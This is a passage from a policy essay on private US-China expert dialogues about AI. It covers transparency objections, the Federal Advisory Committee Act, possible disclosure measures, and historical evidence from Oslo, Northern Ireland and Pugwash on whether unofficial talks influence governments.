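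The fourth complaint is that outsiders can't check claims made in private. In 2025 the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, chose five scientists who question mainstream climate science to write a report on the effects of greenhouse gases. They met in secret at least 18 times. After the report appeared in July, more than 85 scientists and experts published a 459-page response calling it biased and full of errors, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump administration’s climate skepticism effort violated federal law, judge rules* (2026). The critics could respond only because the Energy Department had published the report.

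Nobody gets the chance to check a remark made at an off-the-record dinner. Suppose an American scientist tells Chinese delegates that her company's test catches 19 out of 20 attempts to get help with a biological weapon. A delegate who doubts the figure cannot ask an independent tester about it, but will probably report it, unchecked, to officials in Beijing. This objection is much stronger for meetings that are fully off the record than for those under the Chatham House Rule, which would let the delegate ask the tester about the figure without saying where it came from.

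Finally, agreement among like-minded people can pass for expert consensus. Suppose 40% of the experts in a field support a proposal, and the organisers' wish for constructive guests makes supporters three times as likely as others to receive an invitation. The expected share of supporters in the room is then

(0.4 × 3) / (0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 1) = 1.2 / 1.8 ≈ 67%.

In a group of 24, about 16 people would favour the proposal before anybody spoke. A readout could truthfully report that most participants supported it, and a minister could easily conclude that most experts do. Bommasani and colleagues explain that experts make very different predictions about risks for which the evidence is partial, and that their disagreement can prompt governments to gather more evidence. A minister who hears only that experts agree has less reason to fund that work.

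### What the law requires

American law already requires openness from many groups that advise the government. Under the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972, advisory committees must announce their meetings, open them to the public, accept statements from interested people, and keep detailed minutes of attendance, discussions and conclusions (United States Code, *Advisory committee procedures*, 2022). An agency can close a session, but it must give its reasons in writing, and the committee must publish a summary of its activities at least once a year. The current regulations, in eCFR's *Federal Advisory Committee Management* (2025), require seven days' notice and give the chair 90 days to certify the minutes. Earlier rules required 15 days' notice, according to Congressional Research Service's *Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)*.

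The Act covers groups that the president or an agency has "established or utilized" to get advice. In *Public Citizen v. Department of Justice* (1989), the Supreme Court ruled out a reading that would cover a private dialogue merely because its recommendations go to government agencies. For decades the Justice Department had asked a 14-member committee of the American Bar Association, a private body of lawyers, to rate possible federal judges. The committee interviewed people in confidence and kept its reports secret. Two organisations argued that the Act entitled them to its records.

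The Court held that the Act did not apply to the bar association's committee. Justice William Brennan called "utilize" a "woolly verb" and reasoned that, read literally, it would cover almost any group whose views a president sought, including a civil rights organisation or the president's own party. Under the current regulations, the government "utilizes" a committee only if it exercises "actual management or control" over the committee.

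Three versions of the same AI meeting show where the line falls.

- The Commerce Department chooses 12 outside experts, runs their meetings and asks for joint recommendations. The Act applies.
- The department invites the same 12 people and asks each for a personal opinion. The Act doesn't apply, because the regulations exempt groups whose members give individual advice.
- A think tank brings the 12 together with Chinese experts and sends the department their joint text. The Act doesn't apply, because a private organisation created the group and runs it.

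The government can be closely involved with a group without bringing it under the Act. *Federal Advisory Committee Act*, a chapter of a legal reference work, cites a 1999 case about a panel that a consultant assembled because its contract with the Environmental Protection Agency required one. The agency had to approve the panel's members, but the court still found that the agency had neither established nor utilized the panel. In a 2005 case involving Vice President Dick Cheney, a court held that only people with a vote or a veto are members of a committee. Company executives without either can therefore join the discussions of a committee of officials without making it an advisory committee.

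The Act has more effect on groups the government creates. Congress set up the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in 2018, with 15 members. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, sued in 2019, complaining that the commission worked "almost entirely in secret". In *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Judge Trevor McFadden of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled that the commission had to obey the Act. EPIC (2020) reported that five weeks later the commission announced its first public plenary meeting.

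Legal remedies can also come too late. In January 2026 another judge ruled that the Energy Department had broken the Act by keeping its climate group secret, despite the department's argument that the group's five scientists merely exchanged facts with officials. But the judge would not stop the department from using the group's report, which the Environmental Protection Agency had already relied on in proposing to repeal a major finding on greenhouse gases.

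Freedom of information law offers another route, because it covers records that an agency holds, possibly including a document from a private dialogue or notes of a briefing, but it can be slow. In September 2026 the campaign group Protect Democracy sued under that law for the US government's rules for deciding which advanced AI models companies may release. Its *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026) alleges that officials built this system "almost entirely in secret". If campaigners have to sue to see the government's own rules, they are unlikely to learn what guests said at a think tank's private meeting.

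Brennan's worry is a good reason not to extend the Act to every private gathering, since people should be able to meet and form opinions without a federal officer present. A narrower rule could instead require agencies to publish a list of the unofficial dialogues that brief them, with any recommendations they receive. This rule would apply when private talks begin to affect policy, without regulating the talks themselves.

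The Logan Act of 1799 can also apply to American participants. It makes it a crime for citizens to deal with a foreign government without authority if they intend to influence its conduct in a dispute with the United States. Only two indictments under it are known, in 1803 and 1852, and neither led to a conviction. The practical risk is political. Guest and colleagues warn that officials may see a dialogue as an unauthorised attempt to make foreign policy, and advise facilitators to make clear that participants represent only themselves.

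Competition law is a more serious concern when AI companies meet each other. Rivals who agree to delay a model or limit its use may break the law on restraint of trade, and a safety motive does not automatically protect them. Private meetings also make it harder to show that nobody discussed prices or customers. The Justice Department issued guidelines as early as 1950 to stop government advisory panels from giving industry leaders cover for anticompetitive behaviour. Later efforts to strengthen those guidelines led to the 1972 Act.

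### What organisers could disclose

Defenders of private meetings can accept many of these objections and still keep secret who said what, because organisers can publish much other information. The table gives rough judgements of how far seven measures would address each objection and how much they would reduce candour.

| Measure | Missing voices | Narrow question | Hidden influence | Unchecked claims | False consensus | Cost in candour |
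|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants' names | no | partly | partly | no | partly | low to moderate |
| Funders | no | no | partly | no | no | very low |
| Agenda in advance | partly | partly | partly | no | no | low |
| Readout | no | no | no | partly | no | low to moderate |
| Dissenting views | no | partly | no | partly | mostly | moderate |
| Delayed record | no | partly | mostly, but late | mostly, but late | mostly, but late | high |
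| Outside reviewers | partly | partly | partly | mostly | partly | low to moderate |

Publishing a list of participants lets outsiders count the company employees and notice who is missing. The main drawback is that some people will not come. Guest and colleagues report that the Johnson administration avoided the Pugwash conferences for fear that opponents would accuse it of dealing with communist stooges. In 2023 they suggested publishing only some of the names and saying openly that the list is incomplete, although the missing names may be the ones outsiders most want to know.

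Dialogues currently vary in how much they disclose about who takes part. NCUSCR published its list of delegates, which shows that full disclosure is possible even when relations are tense. The July 2026 Brookings podcast identifies Edelman and Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University as counterparts in their dialogue but does not list the other participants.

Naming donors has almost no effect on candour, because it reveals nothing about what anyone said. It can damage a meeting's reputation, but readers should still know who the donors are. Pugwash seems to have lost credibility in the United States because much of its money came from Cyrus Eaton, whom critics thought too friendly to communism. On the web page for its podcast, Brookings says only that it has "a diverse array of funders". Founders Pledge, by contrast, published the size of the Brookings grant that it made or advised on. Hosts could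 easily list donors and amounts at the end of every readout.

If hosts publish the agenda a few weeks ahead, people they did not invite can point out what is missing. Hosts could also let any member of the public submit a written statement, as the advisory committee rules do. A union could then send evidence about automated dismissals, though nobody would have to read it. An early agenda might encourage governments to give their participants instructions, but Chinese delegates often bring prepared statements anyway. The Brookings podcast describes broad themes, such as cyber and biological risks, which give outsiders less to respond to than a list of sessions would.

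A readout shows the public that a meeting reached some conclusion and gives outside experts something to check. Guest and colleagues add that it can identify questions on which participants are uncertain and want more research. But because the hosts write the readout, it will rarely record that a session went badly. Vague attribution also limits its value. In Thornton and Sparkman's report, for example, "participants" could mean two people or everyone.

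A detailed readout is riskier when the hosts also publish the names of those who attended. Suppose it says that "a company scientist" admitted a weakness in safety tests, and the list contains two company scientists. A reader has a one-in-two chance of guessing who it was. With the invented figures used earlier, an expert stays silent once the chance of exposure reaches 0.3, so the description would have to fit at least four people on the list. Organisers who want to publish both a detailed readout and the names should describe speakers in broad terms.

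Organisers can show disagreement without naming anyone. The bar association's committee told the Justice Department whether each rating was unanimous or had only majority support. A dialogue's organisers could put the same information under each recommendation. In a small delegation, people may still guess who objected, and some participants would rather keep quiet than prevent a unanimous result.

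A 2025 conference at Asilomar, held 50 years after the original, went further. It published 27 appeals written by separate groups of attendees, each of which needed the support of only 10% of those voting. Making Science Public's *Asilomar 1975 and 2025* (2026) argues that this has a drawback. The scientists of 1975 made a commitment that the US National Institutes of Health could turn into policy, but the 2025 appeals don't bind the people who signed them, so a regulator has nothing similar to adopt. Participants in a Track II meeting cannot bind their governments anyway, so they would lose little by reporting accurately how much support a proposal had.

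A full record, released after some years, would let researchers see who steered the discussion, which claims turned out wrong and how much disagreement the final text left out. Historians would welcome such a record of the Pugwash meetings. But it would probably reduce candour more than any other measure, since members of the Fed's committee became more scripted even with a five-year delay. An archive can also leak, or a court can order its release. AI changes quickly, so a weakness in a 2026 model may no longer embarrass anyone by 2029, but an admission about a government's plans could still end a career. A record of arguments without names might be a reasonable compromise, at least for technical sessions.

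Hosts could ask experts who were not invited to review the draft text and the meeting's main factual claims, without telling them who made the claims. This would address the complaint about unchecked claims better than a readout would, because reviewers could correct errors before they reached officials. It would also mean a few more people who might leak. The reviewers would need some independence, since those chosen by the hosts may share the hosts' views.

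Journalists can play a similar role. Paul Berg, the main organiser of the 1975 Asilomar conference, thought their presence had kept it from looking like "a secretive meeting of scientists". Guest and colleagues suspected that privacy usually matters more, but suggested considering letting journalists attend when a meeting needs wide public legitimacy. A meeting that hopes to shape rules for a technology used by more than a billion people seems to need that legitimacy.

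Organizers should routinely name their funders and publish an agenda, since doing so has few drawbacks. When a meeting sends recommendations to governments, the benefits of outside review and of reporting how many participants supported each recommendation probably outweigh the drawbacks. Organizers of a private seminar that makes no recommendations can justify disclosing less.

### What disclosure leaves untouched

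A meeting can exclude people even if its host publishes what was said. The Future of Life Institute put the schedule and all the talks from its 2017 conference online, far more than most Track II hosts release. Blue and Hogan's objection still stands, because the institute had chosen who would discuss the principles. Adding a few outsiders may not help much. After the 1975 Asilomar meeting, scientists facing the threat of legislation added a handful of public-interest representatives to the committee that advised on recombinant DNA research. Jasanoff, Hurlbut and Saha doubt that this token representation affected policy.

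A record also cannot include options that nobody in the room thought of, or the conversation over drinks, where delegates are often most candid. Participants form relationships that outsiders lack. After several rounds, a company scientist may be able to phone a former official who knows whom to call in government. No published document will give a warehouse worker or a diplomat from a small country the same access.

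Governments can reduce this advantage by publishing any proposal they take from a private dialogue and inviting comments before they act on it. Even then, the delegates may have spent years working out the proposal and its wording, while everyone else has a few weeks to respond.

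## The doubt that unofficial talks move governments, and the record across many conflicts

Sceptics, including some former officials, doubt that private meetings have the hidden influence other critics fear. They think governments act when their interests and domestic politics allow it, and that a few dozen experts can't change either. Some add that the talks can do harm, because a rival may use them to gain time or technical knowledge.

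### Binding promises, stalling and shared words

Experts cannot commit a state to anything. When the Beijing delegates recommended in October 2025 that neither country conduct cyber-attacks on the other's AI data centres, no military unit had to change its plans. Even leaders' promises and official crisis lines can fail, and a professor's signature carries much less weight. Kimmel, a former American diplomat who now works on AI safety, gives the example of a 2015 agreement in which China and the United States each promised not to steal trade secrets by hacking "with the intent of providing competitive advantages" to their companies. Kimmel calls the deal short-lived and unenforceable, because neither side trusted the other to judge intent. In 2023, when a Chinese spy balloon crossed the United States, the American defence secretary tried to reach his Chinese counterpart on a crisis line,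 and the Chinese military didn't connect the call.

This objection is right about what unofficial talks can finish, but it has little bearing on their defenders' main claim, which is that experts can work out ideas for officials to take over. Kimmel polled former US officials and people from the Track II world, and found the former officials less hopeful about government talks on AI. Kimmel still wants governments to draw on what the experts know.

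A rival may also use talks to stall. Kimmel describes a vocal camp in Washington that thinks China has little reason to make concessions in direct talks and benefits from long negotiations because they delay change. Either government may also want a dialogue mainly to look responsible, or to have something to announce after a tense summit. The danger is greater in wars. Danneman argues in *Committing to Bargain* (2013) that a warring side can use negotiations, especially during a ceasefire, to build up its forces with no intention of bargaining. He adds that capable outsiders can discourage this by threatening to punish it.

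No outsider can punish both the United States and China. But stalling works only if the other side holds back while the talks continue. If Washington postponed a new rule on chip exports for six months to keep a dialogue alive, Beijing would gain six months, but it would gain very little if Washington issued the rule on schedule. A Track II meeting involves no ceasefire and its participants cannot postpone anything, so it is a poor tool for stalling unless officials begin to treat it as a reason to wait. This fits Kimmel's advice to leave export controls in the economic talks that already deal with them.

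Guest and Williams (2024) report in *Topics for track IIs*, a brief from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, that American policymakers also sometimes object to making concessions to China just so that talks can take place. This is a stronger argument against official talks than against unofficial ones, which private hosts can arrange without any concession from a government.

Sceptics also note that two sides can agree to the same wording and mean different things by it. In July 2026 Xi called for AI that is "secure and controllable". Kimmel notes that such words could mean protecting users, or protecting a country's own technology industry and national security from foreigners. An agreement on "controllable AI" could leave each government free to do what it had already planned.

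Experts seem better placed than ministers to deal with this problem because they have time to replace a vague word with a test. They could define a controllable system as one that its operator can shut down within a minute and that does not copy itself to other computers. American and Chinese engineers could check both conditions without agreeing about politics. But some agreements are possible only because they are vague, and a precise definition may show that the two sides never agreed.

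### What a meeting might give away

The objection most specific to AI is that a meeting on safety could help a rival build stronger systems. Guest and Williams divide this worry into two. "Proliferation" means spreading knowledge of how to build systems that are useful for attack, or for both civilian and military purposes. "Unintended capabilities disclosure" means revealing how capable a country's systems are when its government wanted to keep that secret.

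Proliferation is hard to avoid because some safety methods also make a model more useful. One is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and developers train the model to produce the kind those people prefer. The method helps developers steer a model away from dangerous behaviour and towards whatever else they want. A scientist who explains how to improve the method may therefore make a rival's models safer and more capable, including any that the rival's military uses.

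Someone can reveal capabilities without describing any method. If a delegate mentions that her company has started testing whether its model could help make a biological weapon, listeners may conclude that the model may soon be able to. They may draw a similar conclusion if a company suddenly tightens its precautions, or if several Americans keep returning to the danger of AI-enabled hacking. Guest and Williams point out that such guesses may be wrong. A rival that guesses correctly could prepare for a strength or exploit a weakness.

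Their answer is to choose topics that don't require secret information. Delegates can compare China's way of regulating AI, mostly through one national regulator, with the American and British use of several. They can discuss how outside auditors should examine a model, what "red lines" no developer should cross, or what a newly published experiment implies about accidents. Some technical subjects are also fairly safe, such as detecting abnormal behavior in a system or preventing failures when many AI systems interact. Details of how a company protects its model weights, the numbers that encode what a trained model can do, should stay off the agenda.

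This deals with much of the problem, but Guest and Williams acknowledge that talks about red lines or accidents might be more productive if people could describe what they had seen in unreleased systems. Confidentiality is supposed to encourage remarks like the company scientist's private admission that her employer's tests miss a lot, but a security official would like to prevent them. If everyone sticks to published facts, privacy still protects their opinions and doubts, but they will exchange less new information. The list of safer topics also does nothing to prevent spying on delegates, a danger Guest and Williams leave aside.

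It is also unclear whether disclosure would make countries race harder to build powerful AI. Guest and Williams cite one mathematical model in which knowing more about rivals makes a race more dangerous, and a later one in which this happens only if a small lead greatly improves the chance of winning. Governments that overestimate a rival may race hardest, in which case some disclosure could calm them. The stronger reason for caution is that a country may not want its rival to know its AI capabilities.

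### Why success rates mislead

These replies make unofficial talks sound reasonable, but they don't show that the talks work. The obvious test is to compare disputes with and without such talks, but that comparison is biased because talks are more likely where a settlement was already likely.

Scholars of negotiation call a dispute "ripe" when both sides have reasons to look for a way out. Pruitt (2008), in *Back-channel Communication in the Settlement of Conflict*, writes that leaders must either think that fighting on is hopeless, too costly or too risky, or be under pressure from powerful outsiders to stop. They must also have some hope of reaching an agreement they can accept through talks. The same conditions make people willing to attend an unofficial meeting.

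In a hypothetical set of 100 disputes, 50 are ripe for settlement and 50 are not. Ripe disputes settle 60% of the time and unripe ones 10% of the time, whether or not anyone holds unofficial talks. Organisers hold talks in 40 of the ripe disputes and 10 of the unripe ones.

| | Ripe disputes | Unripe disputes | Total settled | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With talks | 24 of 40 settle | 1 of 10 settles | 25 of 50 | 50% |
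| Without talks | 6 of 10 settle | 4 of 40 settle | 10 of 50 | 20% |

In this example, disputes with talks settle two and a half times as often, even though the talks have no effect. The difference disappears if we compare ripe disputes with ripe ones and unripe with unripe. Now suppose the talks raise the settlement rate in ripe disputes from 60% to 70%. The overall settlement rate becomes 58% with talks, against 20% without, but the talks account for only eight points of that 38-point difference.

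The bias can also make useless talks look harmful. If organisers choose the hardest cases, and hold talks in 10 ripe disputes and 40 unripe ones, the two success rates are reversed. Correcting for ripeness is hard because nobody can measure it directly, and inferring that a dispute was ripe because it settled makes the argument circular.

Organisers of unofficial talks seem to write proposals when there are official negotiations to receive them. In the Israeli-Palestinian projects that Çuhadar and Dayton catalogued, organisers ran 28 projects designed to produce proposals for negotiators between the 1993 Oslo accord and the collapse of the peace process in 2000. From then until 2004 they ran nine. The later period was shorter, but organisers ran 14 projects designed to build relationships in each period. A count of proposals and progress in the same years would therefore show that they went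 together, but not which caused the other.

Böhmelt (2010), in *The effectiveness of tracks of diplomacy strategies in third-party interventions*, tried to account for selection statistically. Earlier research on unofficial diplomacy consisted mostly of case studies, and this was the first study to test the different tracks on a large number of cases. It covers mediation, in which an outsider helps the parties to a conflict reach a settlement. The outsider may be official, such as a state or the United Nations, or unofficial, such as a charity or a private individual.

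Böhmelt used a Heckman selection model, which estimates which conflicts attract mediation and how well mediation turns out where it happens. The model allows for unmeasured factors that might affect both. For example, a leader's private willingness to compromise might make mediation more likely to begin and to succeed. Official mediators tended to do best, which Böhmelt attributes to their greater leverage and resources. Official and unofficial efforts together could do better than either alone.

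The results support the sceptics on the main point, because experts lack leverage. They also partly support defenders of Track II, because unofficial work seems able to add to official work. The study corrects for differences between conflicts that get mediators and conflicts that don't, but the conflicts that attract officials may also differ from those that attract charities. Private groups may also join in when official talks are already going well. And most US-China meetings on AI have two hosts and no mediator, so the study is better evidence about unofficial diplomacy in general than about these meetings.

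### Whether ideas reach the negotiators

Other researchers have studied transfer directly, but less often than one might expect. De Vries and Maoz note in *Tracking for peace* that Israelis and Palestinians have held numerous Track II meetings, but that researchers have rarely examined their effects.

The most encouraging findings come from Fisher's *Paving the Way*, a 2005 collection that compares unofficial work in nine conflicts, from the confrontation between Indonesia and Malaysia in the 1960s to the peace process between Peru and Ecuador in the late 1990s. Çuhadar and Dayton summarise the collection as showing that such efforts often had a positive effect on peacemaking. The case studies can show how unofficial work influences official negotiations, but not how often it does, because Fisher set out to gather the strongest evidence of success. The introduction is titled *Analyzing Successful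 Transfer Effects in Interactive Conflict Resolution*.

Studies that did not start from successes are less encouraging. Çuhadar (2009), in *Assessing Transfer from Track Two Diplomacy*, followed four Israeli-Palestinian initiatives on water and on Jerusalem. They affected the negotiating process, partly through what people learned from them, more than the outcome. An initiative affected the outcome only once, when the organisers had carried out their plan for passing results to the official negotiations well, the negotiators were open to outside information, and there was the political will to act. One success is too few to tell whether all three conditions were necessary, but organisers control only the first.

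Çuhadar also found that transfer worked less well when it was lopsided, with ideas or people from the unofficial talks reaching one side's negotiators more than the other's. This could easily happen in US-China talks on AI. If Chinese delegates have closer ties to their government than the Americans have to theirs, Beijing may learn more from a meeting than Washington does.

Many organisers do not seem to have planned how their meetings would influence official policy. Çuhadar and Dayton interviewed people who ran Israeli-Palestinian projects and brought others together in two workshops. Most took care to invite the "right" people, but had only vague ideas about how those people would change policy, and showed little interest in how official decisions get made. Nearly half worried about relying on the "usual suspects", the same participants who already favoured peace. Organisers also rarely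 coordinated with each other, partly because they competed for the same donors.

Projects that did more to pass their ideas to officials had more influence. An Israeli organisation that had run a dialogue on the future of Jerusalem lobbied the American mediators before and during the Camp David summit of July 2000, and the mediators tried out some of its ideas in the negotiations. This was one of the more successful projects at getting ideas into official talks, but the summit ended without an agreement.

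Passing ideas from unofficial talks to official ones is harder still when there are hardly any official negotiations. Paffenholz and Hashem (2022), in *Transfer from Track Two Peacebuilding to Track One Peacemaking*, studied the wars in Yemen and Syria through 31 interviewees and 25 workshop participants who had joined, organised or funded official or unofficial talks. People in both countries tried to pass ideas upwards but mostly failed, mainly because the official ("track one") talks had stalled. One participant in Syria said, "If there is no track one, it is difficult to see the end product."

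One group of Syrian experts met twice, and the UN envoy passed their conclusions, without names, to the government and the opposition. A member of the group had heard nothing back and imagined that the government had "binned" the conclusions. In Yemen, the UN envoy's office suggested questions for unofficial meetings, sent observers and received reports. That is about as good a connection as an organiser could want, yet the person who described it doubted that it meant much unless the parties were negotiating.

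There were some exceptions. During peace talks in Stockholm, the UN envoy met a group of Yemeni women advisers each morning, and one person who was there said parts of the resulting roadmap came directly from their recommendations. Paffenholz and Hashem do not compare drafts to check this. Still, people who run unofficial talks have an incentive to exaggerate their influence, so it is striking how many of those interviewed said they had little.

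### The Oslo channel

Secret talks near Oslo in 1993 are the best-known case of an unofficial meeting leading to an agreement between enemies, but they also show that an agreement may settle little. Israel and the Palestine Liberation Organization (PLO) had been fighting for decades, and Israel had outlawed contact with the PLO for years. Israeli and Palestinian delegations began negotiating openly in 1991, and in January 1993 Norway began hosting a second set of talks in secret.

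PLO officials attended all 12 rounds in Norway. Israel sent two university professors to the first five. According to Pruitt, the professors were in close touch with members of the government, which could still have disowned them. Israel also asked Egypt's president, Hosni Mubarak, to check that the PLO's representative accurately reflected the views of its chairman, Yasser Arafat. Government officials took over the Israeli delegation for the last seven rounds. By August the two sides had a Declaration of Principles and had agreed to recognise each other.

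The secret channel had clear advantages over the public one. After Israel deported 415 activists from the militant group Hamas in December 1992, the Palestinians walked out of the open talks in Washington and stayed away until April. The secret talks began in January, while the Palestinians were still boycotting the Washington talks, and continued. Jan Egeland, a Norwegian official involved in the channel, later wrote that the parties in Washington seemed to spend "almost 100 percent of their time blaming one another", while those in Norway spent nearly all of theirs negotiating.

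The Washington and Norway talks involved the same conflict and the same leaders, but they differed in more than secrecy. Israel had insisted on keeping the PLO out of the Washington delegation, so only the people in Norway could speak for the organisation that would have to carry out a deal. Secrecy probably mattered mostly because it allowed Israel to talk to the PLO at all. The professors opened the channel and officials finished the bargaining, which fits Böhmelt's finding that combined official and unofficial efforts can do better than either kind alone.

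The Declaration provided for limited Palestinian self-government and gradual Israeli withdrawals over a five-year interim period. It put off the hardest subjects: refugees, Jerusalem, Israeli settlements, borders and the status of a Palestinian state. Opponents on both sides then had years to act. In February 1994 an Israeli settler massacred Palestinian worshippers in Hebron. Hamas carried out suicide bombings. In November 1995 an Israeli opposed to the peace process killed the prime minister, Yitzhak Rabin. A government hostile to the process came to power in Israel in 1996 and delayed or renegotiated withdrawals its predecessor had promised. Heavy violence returned after the Camp David summit failed in 2000. The agreement achieved the fourth of the five results set out earlier, a signed deal between governing authorities, but it never became a durable norm.

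In *Back-Channel Negotiation*, Wanis-St. John (2006) blames part of the collapse on secrecy. He studied official secret talks, which he distinguishes from Track II, though he notes that one can turn into the other, as happened in Norway. In his account, secrecy helps leaders reach an early breakthrough because opponents cannot organise against talks they don't know about. Once the deal is public, those opponents feel betrayed, and the leaders have not prepared anyone for the concessions they made. Leaders then anger the people left out if they carry out the agreement, or lose the other side's trust if they delay. They turn to more secret talks to rescue the deal, which makes the problem worse. Uri Savir, an Israeli negotiator, told Wanis-St. John that relying on secret channels had led to "a detachment from public opinion".

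Pruitt adds that the choice of negotiators affected what they agreed. On his view, the small group made an agreement easier to reach but less likely to last. The Palestinians in Norway came from the PLO's leadership in exile. He thinks that if Palestinians from the West Bank had taken part, the two sides would have been more likely to deal with the settlements there, which kept growing after the agreement and provoked much of the later violence. But the talks would also have been harder and might have failed.

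There are many other explanations. The step-by-step design would have given opponents time to organise even if every session had been public, and Wanis-St. John himself thinks that carrying out the agreement quickly would have made it harder to undo. In a study of Norway's role, the Norwegian historian Waage stresses the imbalance of power between a state and a stateless organisation, with a weak mediator between them. Çuhadar and Dayton list several more explanations, including leaders who could not manage their own hard-liners, unprepared negotiators, the lack of a mechanism to enforce what the parties had signed, and shortcomings in American mediation. They report little agreement among analysts about which mattered most. Rabin might also have saved the process had he lived.

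Secret talks in Stockholm make the last possibility hard to dismiss. From September 1994 to October 1995, a group of academics led by Yossi Beilin, an Israeli minister, and Mahmoud Abbas, a senior PLO official, drafted a framework for the hardest issues, which the Declaration had postponed. Prime Minister Rabin was killed days after they finished, and neither side then thought it could reveal the draft, let alone campaign for it. Beilin said he had told the foreign minister about the talks but not Rabin, so nobody knows whether Rabin would have accepted the draft. It had no effect because the politics changed before anyone could use it.

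Northern Ireland offers the best evidence that secrecy alone did not doom Oslo. Enemies there also communicated in secret, through a chain of intermediaries that included a priest, a moderate politician and Irish officials, but they did so for nine years, compared with ten months for Oslo. They used the time to persuade most of the groups that could wreck a settlement, including armed ones, to join open negotiations. Supporters of the resulting Good Friday Agreement of 1998 campaigned for it in a referendum, whereas the Oslo agreement passed Israel's parliament by a small margin. Pruitt concludes that secret talks are dangerous when they are used to make a quick and narrow deal.

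Two conflicts chosen after their outcomes were known cannot prove this. Northern Ireland also differed from Israel and the Palestinian territories in many ways besides the number of people consulted. But the comparison shows that an agreement can survive a secret beginning. Secrecy probably weakened Oslo by leaving out people whose support it needed, though a more open process might have produced no agreement. Wanis-St. John recommends starting in secret and gradually reducing the secrecy, while leaders make a growing public effort to win support.

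### What the older cases need to settle

Supporters of private talks on AI cite scientists' meetings more often than peace processes. One dispute about those meetings is whether changed views reached people with power. In the Oslo peace talks, the professors already knew members of the government, but a scientist at a Cold War conference could have much less direct access. It is also uncertain how much the scientists influenced the ABM Treaty, the 1972 agreement to limit missile defences, since Soviet leaders might have come round to the idea without them.

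Another dispute is whether the results last. Scientists who agree on rules for their own laboratories can follow them immediately, whereas the negotiators in Norway needed the cooperation of settlers and armed groups who had agreed to nothing. AI companies are somewhere in between. Their researchers could adopt a safety practice without a treaty, but would struggle to keep to it if investors objected or a competitor ignored it.

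It is also unclear how well any of these precedents fit AI. In most of the conflicts described here, people were already dying, which gave leaders a reason to look for a way out. Governments and companies can expect large gains from advanced AI now, while the worst harms that experts discuss have not happened. Pruitt's account of when enemies become ready to bargain suggests that this is a bad time to expect concessions. But the United States and China are not at war, and their experts can meet without a third country's help or hiding their travel plans. They may have less time, though. The secret contacts in Northern Ireland took nine years to produce open negotiations, and any technical limits on AI that experts proposed at the start of such a process would probably be obsolete by the end.

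## Did the Pugwash conferences change Soviet arms policy?

Pugwash is the standard example of scientists using private talks to influence a rival power. In 1995 it shared the Nobel Peace Prize with Joseph Rotblat, the physicist who ran it until 1973. Admirers credit it above all with helping to bring about the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty, which banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground, and the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited defences against nuclear missiles. There is good evidence that private talks changed Soviet scientists' minds about missile defence, but much less evidence that those scientists then persuaded Soviet leaders.

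### Who came, who paid and what stayed private

In March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific was far larger than its designers expected and dropped radioactive dust on a Japanese fishing boat. The crew fell ill and one man died. *The Pugwash Conferences and the Global Cold War* (Kraft, Nehring and Sachse, 2018) traces the conferences to the alarm that followed. In 1955 the philosopher Bertrand Russell published a manifesto, also signed by Albert Einstein and nine others, calling on scientists to meet and discuss the danger. Twenty-two scientists from ten countries, including four from the Soviet Union, met in July 1957 at the steel magnate Cyrus Eaton's estate in the Canadian fishing village of Pugwash.

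Eaton paid for several of the early conferences, until the organisers broke with him over his pro-Soviet reputation. After that, money was short. The American group thought it needed $50,000 in 1963 and in most years operated on about half that, according to figures quoted in Karnofsky's *History of Philanthropy Literature Review* (2019), a post for the funder Open Philanthropy. During the 1960s, the science academy of each host country took over the cost of the annual conference.

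A small committee chose the guests, often on a colleague's recommendation. Delegates discussed papers they had read beforehand, and the organisers kept small rooms free for unplanned conversations. Kraft and Sachse (2020) report in *The Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs* that delegates followed the Chatham House Rule, while British Pugwash calls the meetings mainly "off the record", which is stricter. After each conference, the organisers published a statement of its main findings and recommendations, but not how anyone had reached them.

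Rotblat liked to say that delegates represented "nobody but ourselves". This was less true of the Soviet members of the organising committee, who belonged to their country's political elite and had direct links to the Kremlin. The Soviet government hoped to use the conferences to promote its foreign policy. Rotblat and the American biophysicist Eugene Rabinowitch, by contrast, were outsiders whom their own governments distrusted.

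Officials in Washington were deeply suspicious of the conferences. A Senate subcommittee on internal security published a critical study of them in 1961. *Article Review Forum No. 852* (Evangelista, Clavarino and colleagues, 2019), a set of reviews of new research on Pugwash, reports that in the early 1960s the State Department barred members of a government advisory board on arms control from pursuing separate contacts with Soviet scientists through Pugwash. Attitudes softened after a conference in Moscow in 1960, and Washington and London began to send their own advisers.

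John Krige, a historian who contributed to the forum, thinks the contrast between free Western scientists and controlled Eastern ones is too simple. He cites Jerome Wiesner, a presidential science adviser who attended some of the meetings. Krige argues that nobody needed to tell Wiesner what to say because he could be relied on to give the establishment view. This seems right, although a Soviet delegate who departed from the official line risked much more than Wiesner did.

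Close ties to government made Soviet delegates less free to speak, but also made them more worth persuading. A Soviet physicist without those ties might have agreed with the Americans and still had no influence on Soviet policy.

### The sealed boxes and the 1963 test ban

In the early 1960s, the hardest problem in banning nuclear tests was how to catch a government that tested secretly underground. An underground explosion shakes the ground much as a small earthquake does, so scientists using distant instruments could not always tell them apart. The United States wanted inspectors to visit suspicious sites, but the Soviet Union saw them as spies.

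At a Pugwash meeting in 1962, American and Soviet scientists developed a way round this. Each government would allow sealed "black boxes" of instruments on its territory to record tremors automatically. Instruments close to a tremor pick up a clearer signal than those thousands of miles away, which makes it easier to locate the source and judge whether it was an earthquake. The boxes would need no resident foreign staff, and their seals would show any tampering.

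The idea reached the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, who offered in a December 1962 letter to President Kennedy to accept a few automatic stations on Soviet soil and two or three inspections a year. The United States wanted more inspections, and the two sides never agreed on a number. In 1963 they settled for a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each country could detect explosions from outside the other's borders. Because the treaty did not cover underground tests, it did not need black boxes and did not provide for them.

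None of the scientists' proposal therefore survived in the treaty. Officials took it up, which is the third of the five results set out earlier, but it went no further. British Pugwash nevertheless says the 1962 meeting and later discussions "influenced the signing". They may have done so indirectly, by showing each government that the other was willing to look for a compromise. But the negotiators reached agreement by setting aside the problem the boxes were meant to solve, so the claim needs better evidence than the box proposal.

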